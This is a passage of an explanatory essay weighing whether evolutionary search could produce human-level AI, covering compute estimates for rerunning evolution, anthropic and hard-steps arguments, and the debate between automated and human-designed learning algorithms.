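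Cotra adds that population sizes in nature depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, and are probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can easily die by accident. An engineer could use a smaller population and test each candidate more reliably.

The possible savings in computation are large but very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom say they could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but that the argument might need as many as 30. They doubt the savings would be enough for the argument to succeed.

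Starting from an advanced brain would greatly reduce the computation needed. If 10⁷ human ancestors were alive at any given time in the six million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees', and each brain performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, their brains performed about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of Cotra's figure. But engineers would first need a working model of an ape's brain.

Cotra also compares evolution with AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP, which is less than one second of evolution at her rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second. In its own domain, AlphaStar is far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which are the most one would expect from one second of evolution. This is good evidence that people can produce some abilities with much less computation than evolution used. But AlphaStar learned mainly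 by gradients, so its success does not show that engineers could make simulated evolution equally efficient.

### The cost of simulating a world

The neuron counts leave out the environment, which nature provided. Ahuja and Schmidt report Jennifer Lin's objection that a rerun of evolution would also need a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one that evolution searched, and a way to connect the brains to the environment, such as simulated bodies with senses and limbs.

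Nuño Sempere suggested using existing simulations to estimate the computation required. A computer that runs the game Minecraft well can perform about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and one detailed simulation of the atmosphere used a machine capable of about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running these machines for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP respectively, both negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

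But one copy of Minecraft can't hold 10²¹ animals. If each animal needed its own Minecraft computer to simulate its surroundings, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. A shared world would take much less. Suppose the environment gets as much computation as all the brains together, so that the total is only twice that for the brains alone. Each square metre of the Earth's surface then gets 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and a patch ten metres square has four times the power of the Minecraft computer, which may be enough for large animals. The worms get much less, only 10,000 FLOP per second each, because there are about two million of them per square metre on Cotra's figures.

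*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* makes the more radical objection that there is no reason to count only the computation done by neurons. Counting the brain's computation makes sense when a child learns, because learning improves the brain. Evolution improves DNA, which changes according to which organisms survive, and survival depends on digestion, disease and the weather as well as on neurons.

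The essay therefore counts atoms, assuming 10²⁸ per person, 10¹⁰ people, and one operation per atom per second. It multiplies this by a million, which is a guess, to include other life and the environment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The essay gives 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt correct.) One operation per atom per second is probably far too few, since every atom's movement depends on the atoms around it.

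Shulman and Bostrom reply that the environment most like nature is unlikely to be the best one for evolving intelligence. Engineers could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning, and could test each candidate without simulating its whole life. Some AI programs already work in very simple environments, such as games and mathematical proofs, that take little computation to simulate. Using robots in the real world would avoid simulating the environment, but generations would pass no faster than in nature, and important steps could take millions of years.

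This reply is a convincing objection to counting atoms, but it weakens the original argument. The history of life is evidence that the Earth was a good enough environment for intelligence to evolve, not that a simplified world would be. Ahuja and Schmidt faced this problem when they tried to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligent life. They gave up, partly because the answer would depend on speculation about what might work instead of on what did. The built-in limits of Avida and POET also give little reason to expect that a simplified world would be enough.

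### What the estimate bounds

Some people use Cotra's evolution anchor as an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level AI. They reason that if 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to rerun evolution, the most efficient way to create such an AI can't need more. This holds only if brains account for most of the computation and the rerun would succeed. Cotra estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that a transformative system would need more than the anchor, given the algorithms of 2020, and says that 25 per cent would also be defensible.

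Another method could need far less computation than the anchor, so the anchor is not a lower bound. Steven Byrnes, for example, objects to the whole analogy, arguing that people can write a learning algorithm instead of evolving one. The anchor also doesn't measure how much computation it would take to evolve the weights of a network that people have already designed. That depends on the number of weights that matter and on how informative the score is.

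The anchor also assumes that Earth's history was reasonably typical. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, a computer that replayed the process once would almost certainly produce nothing intelligent.

### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Evolution produced human-level intelligence on the only planet we have been able to study closely, but that doesn't show it needed little luck, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it failed. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one case in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence, and another in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone who asks how much luck evolution needed lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

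Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar that bats use to navigate. We would not expect to find sonar on Earth if it were extremely hard to evolve, so its presence is evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because we would find it here however hard it was to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ creatures are only enough to try every string of about 133 bits, and a human genome holds about six billion bits. Evolution must therefore have had useful intermediate steps, as an evolutionary algorithm does on an easy problem. But this doesn't show how often such steps exist on a planet.

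Philosophers disagree about how to reason when the evidence depends on the observer's existence. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare the two leading approaches. Suppose ten people exist if a fair coin lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten and have to decide how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all the people in the experiment. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 1 in 100. Once you learn that you are in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

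The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number cancels this advantage, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

SIA strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence is common over the hypothesis that it is extremely rare. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers under the first hypothesis, so SIA makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh this. However, SIA doesn't favour intelligence evolving as easily as possible, because it would then usually appear earlier in a planet's history than it did on Earth.

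This would rescue the second premise, but many people find SIA hard to accept. For example, under SIA, anyone who gives a positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) does not settle how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every one of them will find that intelligence evolved, so we cannot infer the difficulty from our own existence. Other facts about the Earth can still be informative, because observers would not necessarily see them. Shulman and Bostrom use two kinds of such evidence.

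### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom first consider intelligence outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The lines leading to crows and elephants split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, and both are also highly intelligent.

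Humans could have evolved on a planet without clever octopuses or crows. If evolving a crow's intelligence from a simple nervous system took incredible luck, it would be very surprising that several separate branches of animals evolved something similar. That they did is fairly strong evidence against this one important way in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

It leaves some other possibilities open. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure genetic feature that made larger brains possible later. Eyes show how this could happen, since they evolved in many separate lines but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

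The last stage, from a crow's intelligence to a human's, has happened only once as far as we know. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach human-level intelligence on any planet might usually prevent a second. Humans have driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need.

### The timing of hard steps

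The second kind of evidence is how long intelligence took to appear. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that it took a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime. He found this suspicious because there is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a planet. If the typical time were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, so that most planets like the Earth never produce intelligence.

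A "hard step" in this argument is one that is unlikely to happen in the time available, as *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) explains. Suppose intelligence needs n hard steps in a fixed order, each with a constant small chance of happening in any year. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable lifetime T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

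(t / T)ⁿ

Human intelligence appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion years, so t/T is about 0.8. The table shows what this implies.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion |

Shulman concludes that the evolution of intelligence probably involved between zero and seven improbable steps, with no more than one since the first primates. A number as high as 100 is implausible. This would help an engineer who could start from something like a primate brain, because evolution probably needed little luck after that point.

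However, the timing shows how many hard steps there were but not how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom explain this with an analogy from Robin Hanson, in which a person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only about the successes. In the successful attempts, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long as the other hard locks, because any longer would have meant failure. Similarly, one of the Earth's steps could have been extremely unlikely without affecting the timing we see.

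Erdil tried to estimate how much this could add to the computation. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he used a model of Hanson's in which one planet in 10²⁰ produces an expanding civilization after about six hard steps. With six equally hard steps, a run k times longer is about k⁶ times as likely to succeed. Engineers could therefore simulate one planet for about 2,000 times longer instead of simulating 10²⁰ planets.

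Erdil estimates that the increase is at most a factor of a million, which would raise Cotra's figure to no more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP. He also suggests that there could be no increase if all the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last ten million years, since a hard step is unlikely to have occurred in so short a period. This holds only if engineers can start with everything that evolved before then.

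The hard-steps model may be wrong. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges its basic assumptions by looking at how life and the Earth's surface changed together. It argues that the evolution of humans, or something like them, was more predictable than the model implies, though not inevitable. For example, if large active animals could not evolve until the air held enough oxygen, humans could have appeared late even if none of the steps was improbable.

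That would strengthen the second premise, because a rerun would need less luck. It might also let engineers skip long periods when life couldn't advance until the planet changed. But a simulation would also have to reproduce or replace the environmental changes that evolution depended on, and Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP doesn't include that.

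## Whether human-level AI needs an evolutionary outer loop

By the estimates in the previous section, rerunning natural evolution in full would take more computation than anyone could obtain. An outer loop that only searches for a good learner would need far less, because the learner would acquire its knowledge on its own. Some researchers think general AI will probably come from automating this search, while others expect people to keep designing the learners.

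### Clune's argument for automating the design

Jeff Clune makes the case for automation in *AI-GAs*, whose title is short for "AI-generating algorithms". His argument has four premises:

1. Learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. In computer vision, programmers wrote edge and texture detectors until about 2012, when networks that learned their own features overtook them.
2. The same can happen to three things people still design: a system's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments it trains in.
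3. The alternative is extremely hard. People would have to find the right version of every building block of intelligence and then make them all work together. Clune lists more than 50 candidates, and the successful combinations he knew of had used about six to thirteen.
4. Computers will keep getting more powerful, and an automated search can use all the computation it gets.

Clune concludes that automating all three is more likely to produce general AI first, though he is very uncertain about this. He expected hand-designed systems to perform better in the near and medium term.

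The first premise is well supported for features but much less so for whole designs. In 2019 Clune could point out that an architecture found by search held the record on ImageNet, the standard image recognition test, but those evolved architectures did not last.

The development of today's language models also counts against the third premise. Researchers built them from a fairly short list of components and trained them on huge amounts of human-written text. Clune's two options left out this route, in which people design a general learner and human culture supplies most of the training material.

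Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that the outer loop has to be evolutionary. Clune says that evolution isn't required and that policy gradients can also run the loop. MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) uses gradients too. It searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps, by computing how a small change in those weights would affect the result of the later learning. Clune does rely on evolution to generate training environments, and his main example is POET's obstacle courses.

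### Unplanned stepping stones

Clune bases his case for letting a program invent its own environments on Stanley and Lehman, who argue that an ambitious goal is a poor guide to the steps that lead to it. Selecting bacteria by IQ score could not produce intelligent beings, because every bacterium would score zero. Similarly, microwave ovens came from work on radar, and rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster would not have led to them. On this view, a search should collect whatever is new and interesting, since nobody can tell which discoveries will matter later.

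Language models are a strong counterexample, because a single fixed objective has guided their learning across a very wide range of ability. Unlike a bacterium taking an IQ test, a network that predicts text gets a useful score from the beginning. It can improve first by learning which letters are common, then by learning words and grammar, and eventually by working out the next line of a calculation.

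Stanley and Lehman could reply that researchers found this route by accident, since the Transformer began as a system for translation. That is fair, but it applies to the history of research, not to what happens inside a program. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) similarly regards the succession of research papers and software as the main evolutionary process in AI so far, because researchers copy and modify the designs that work.

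Hannun also wants more investment in evolutionary computation, partly because natural evolution lasted about a billion times longer than the few years in which a child becomes intelligent. But how long each process took in nature doesn't show how engineers should divide their time, especially if they can replace evolution with another method. Hannun also acknowledges that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to leading machine learning systems.

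### Open-endedness without evolution

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that any superhuman AI must be able to keep making discoveries. They call a system open-ended if it is both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict what it will produce next. It is novel if, however much the observer has seen, there will be later outputs that they would predict less well. It is learnable if seeing more of its past output always improves the observer's predictions.

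Television static is not open-ended, because an observer soon learns its statistics and then finds nothing new. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static is not open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep producing output that is novel to an observer who has learned that dataset. They conclude that a superhuman system would have to test ideas and gather its own evidence, as scientists do. They predicted that gains from scaling up training on passively collected data alone would soon level off.

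That prediction is hard to judge because language models have improved a lot since 2024, but their developers have also used much more reinforcement learning, which goes beyond passively collected data. Hughes and colleagues list reinforcement learning as one of four overlapping paths to open-endedness, along with self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary algorithms.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" includes examples of open-ended systems that were trained with gradients, which shows that evolution is optional. It counts AlphaGo, which improved at Go by playing against itself, as open-ended within that game. It also counts AdA, an agent that practised on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, although AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training. The paper's argument is also about superhuman AI, and a system could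 do the work of a competent adult without making discoveries forever.

### Engineers in place of evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) expects people to write the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his preferred analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code for training an AI, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained system. The engineers who write the code therefore take over evolution's role. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, which suggests that people learn nearly everything they know during their lives.

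Byrnes accepts that automated searches may help by adjusting parts of a human design. He doubts that a search will do most of the design work and produce a learner whose basic principles nobody understands.

One reason is that automated design suits programs that are complicated but quick to test. An image classifier, for example, needs a great many details about how things look but can label thousands of pictures a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to run, and Byrnes thinks it rests on a few general principles that people can work out.

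Slow tests also provide little information. If each candidate must learn for a month before anyone can score it, a ten-year search has time for 120 rounds. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates in each round supplies about ten bits, or 1,200 bits in total, which is only enough to specify about two lines of program text. The search would need 120,000 month-long training runs to get them. Using all the scores would extract more information, but probably not enough to design an unfamiliar kind of mind from scratch.

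Supporters of automated design can reply that small tests are much faster, and that AutoML-Zero used them to evolve backpropagation. That result is still consistent with Byrnes's claim that searches mostly refine what people have built, because AutoML-Zero worked within tight restrictions. The evolved optimizer Lion also fits the claim, since it started from a human design.

A better counterexample is learning from a prompt. A language model can learn a new task from a few examples without changing its weights, although nobody programmed the procedure it uses. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3 does this to some extent, but he doubts that it would be enough for general AI. He also considers a case in which training produces a system that already knows a lot and can keep learning on its own. He calls his argument against this case the weakest part of that discussion. Current language models come closest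 to this case, so he may be wrong about how much of the design an automated process can do. Even so, this would not favor evolution, because the automated process that produced these models was gradient descent.

Byrnes's last argument is that a network that has to learn its own sorting method, built from matrix multiplications, will sort a list far more slowly than an ordinary program would. This matters less now that language models can write and run an ordinary sorting program.

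### The inefficiency of natural selection

Yudkowsky objects to taking evolution as a guide at all. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he points out that natural selection doesn't work as a single designer. Foxes and rabbits evolve in opposition to each other, and neither lineage can acquire venomous fangs by copying the snake's, whereas an engineer can copy a good idea from anywhere.

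Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, also rejects forecasts based on the computation that evolution used. He compares them to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and predicting that human-level AI will arrive in the year when computers can use 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that comparing their wattage is worthless, and he thinks the same is true of computation. He argues that forecasters need to know how much computation AI requires given what people know about designing it, which can't be worked out from biology.

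He recalls an estimate from about 2006 that evolution had used roughly 10⁴³ operations. He dismissed it at the time as far too high, even though he hadn't foreseen that gradient descent would succeed. Rerunning evolution was appealing because it didn't require understanding minds. Knowledge tends to accumulate, so he expected somebody to eventually find a method that needed less computation.

This is a good objection to using such a figure as a best guess, but not to using it as a rough upper limit, which is how some people use Cotra's evolution anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* assesses Cotra's whole forecast and credits her with foreseeing the gains from scaling, but considers her central date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

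The inefficiency of natural selection is also a weaker objection to Clune's proposal than to rerunning evolution in full. Clune agrees that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, and he wants to keep only the parts of the process that mattered. But nobody can estimate how much computation his proposal needs until somebody identifies those parts.

### Why evolved software has stayed simple

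In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) searched surveys and well-known results for non-trivial programs that evolutionary computation had produced from scratch without human help, and found none. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. If evolutionary computation could design minds, one might expect it to have produced some useful software along the way.

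One project he describes advertised the automatic creation of complete programs. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by stray characters, and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". Another review he cites found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

Yampolskiy considers several explanations and settles on the amount of computation required. In the conclusion of *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, he adds that the space of working programs is huge and discrete, so a search that proceeds by small improvements often cannot find one. This matches the problem with random edits described earlier. He is less convincing when he rules out a lack of suitable environments on the grounds that the internet is already very complex. Avida's results suggest that an environment needs to reward the necessary steps, which a complex one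 may not do.

AutoML-Zero may be an exception to Yampolskiy's finding. It started from empty programs and evolved a learning algorithm that many programmers would need more than an hour to write, but only after experts had chosen its basic operations and built its tests. AlphaEvolve handles much longer programs, but it relies on a language model trained on human code, so it doesn't evolve software from scratch in his sense. His claim still looks right for random mutation, but it no longer describes evolutionary search as a whole.

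### Two readings of the "Bitter Lesson"

Both sides appeal to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that simple, general methods that can use growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

Clune takes this as support for automating the design of learning algorithms. If learned chess strategies and image features outperformed hand-written ones, automatically designed learning algorithms should eventually outperform hand-written ones too, and a search for better algorithms can use as much computation as is available.

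People who expect engineers to design the learner read the essay more narrowly, as advice to write an algorithm that can learn facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, rather than program those facts in. On this reading, the Transformer is a success for the lesson, because people designed a general learner that learned the rest through computation.

The essay can't settle this disagreement, because a method can use more computation without using it well. Random search, for example, can use any amount. An outer loop has to produce more capability from additional computation than people would get by using the same computation to train a larger model of a known design. Nobody has shown this for an outer loop that evolves a general-purpose learner.

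### What gradient-trained systems can do in 2026

The most general AI systems in October 2026 are language models trained by gradient descent. The results of one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on two difficult tests show how far this approach has come.

ARC-AGI-3 presents unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The score therefore depends heavily on the software around the model.

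The other test is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Astra had reached 97.6 per cent by September 2026. The test's developers corrected and shortened the problem set between those dates, but this can't plausibly explain such a large rise.

Neither result shows that Astra can do nearly all intellectual work, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that it is a general AI. But no system whose weights evolved from scratch comes close to these scores. The comparison is partly unfair, because gradient-trained models have received far more money and effort. Clune complained in 2019 that the field was mostly committed to hand-designed AI. However, when a useful gradient is available, learning from scores alone also takes more computation than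 using the gradient, so unequal funding doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Language models as the researchers

AI development already has an outer loop in a loose sense, because someone has to change the design between training runs. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Language models could take it over by doing what human researchers do, without blind mutation.

Suppose a training run goes well for 4,000 steps and then collapses. An evolutionary algorithm would record a poor final score and discard the design. A language model could detect from the log that the gradients grew suddenly just before the collapse, and try a lower learning rate in a short test. It would get much more information from one run than the score provides, which largely avoids Byrnes's problem with slow outer loops. AlphaEvolve already uses a language model to write the changes, but a researcher also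 decides which experiments are worth running and why.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how much of its own research works this way. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

These figures warrant caution because Anthropic assessed itself and used its own models to make the ratings. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, since it could lead many routine experiments while people make the few decisions that matter most. The overall percentage doesn't show how much of the work involved new architectures, learning algorithms or training environments, the three things Clune wants to automate.

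### What would change each side's mind

Clune's prediction would fail if people built a human-level AI while choosing most of its architecture, learning algorithm and training tasks themselves. It would gain support if an automatically designed learner outperformed the best human designs at full scale.

That result would also seriously weaken Byrnes's argument, particularly if nobody could explain why the new learner worked. If a language model with fixed weights could keep building new knowledge indefinitely, he would have to give up a different part of his argument, but that ability would have come from gradient descent.

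Hughes and colleagues accept that a suitable fixed dataset could exist in principle. If a model trained only on existing human data became better than people at original research, they would have to concede that open-ended data collection is less important than they thought. Yampolskiy's claim is the easiest to test. Someone would have to evolve a program from scratch, without using a language model, that takes a programmer more than an hour to write. Yudkowsky would have to take biological estimates more seriously if they repeatedly predicted in advance how much computation new AI abilities would require.

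If language models become the main designers of their successors, Clune could point out that the design process had become automatic, and Byrnes that it was still engineering. To test whether evolution contributes anything, researchers could give two groups of AI agents the same model and the same amount of computation. One group would maintain a varied population of designs and select among them by score, while the other would pursue whichever idea it judged most promising. If the first group's designs were better, and the gap grew with the size of the systems they designed, there would be good reason to think the outer loop should be evolutionary. If there were no gap, automating AI research would not require evolution.
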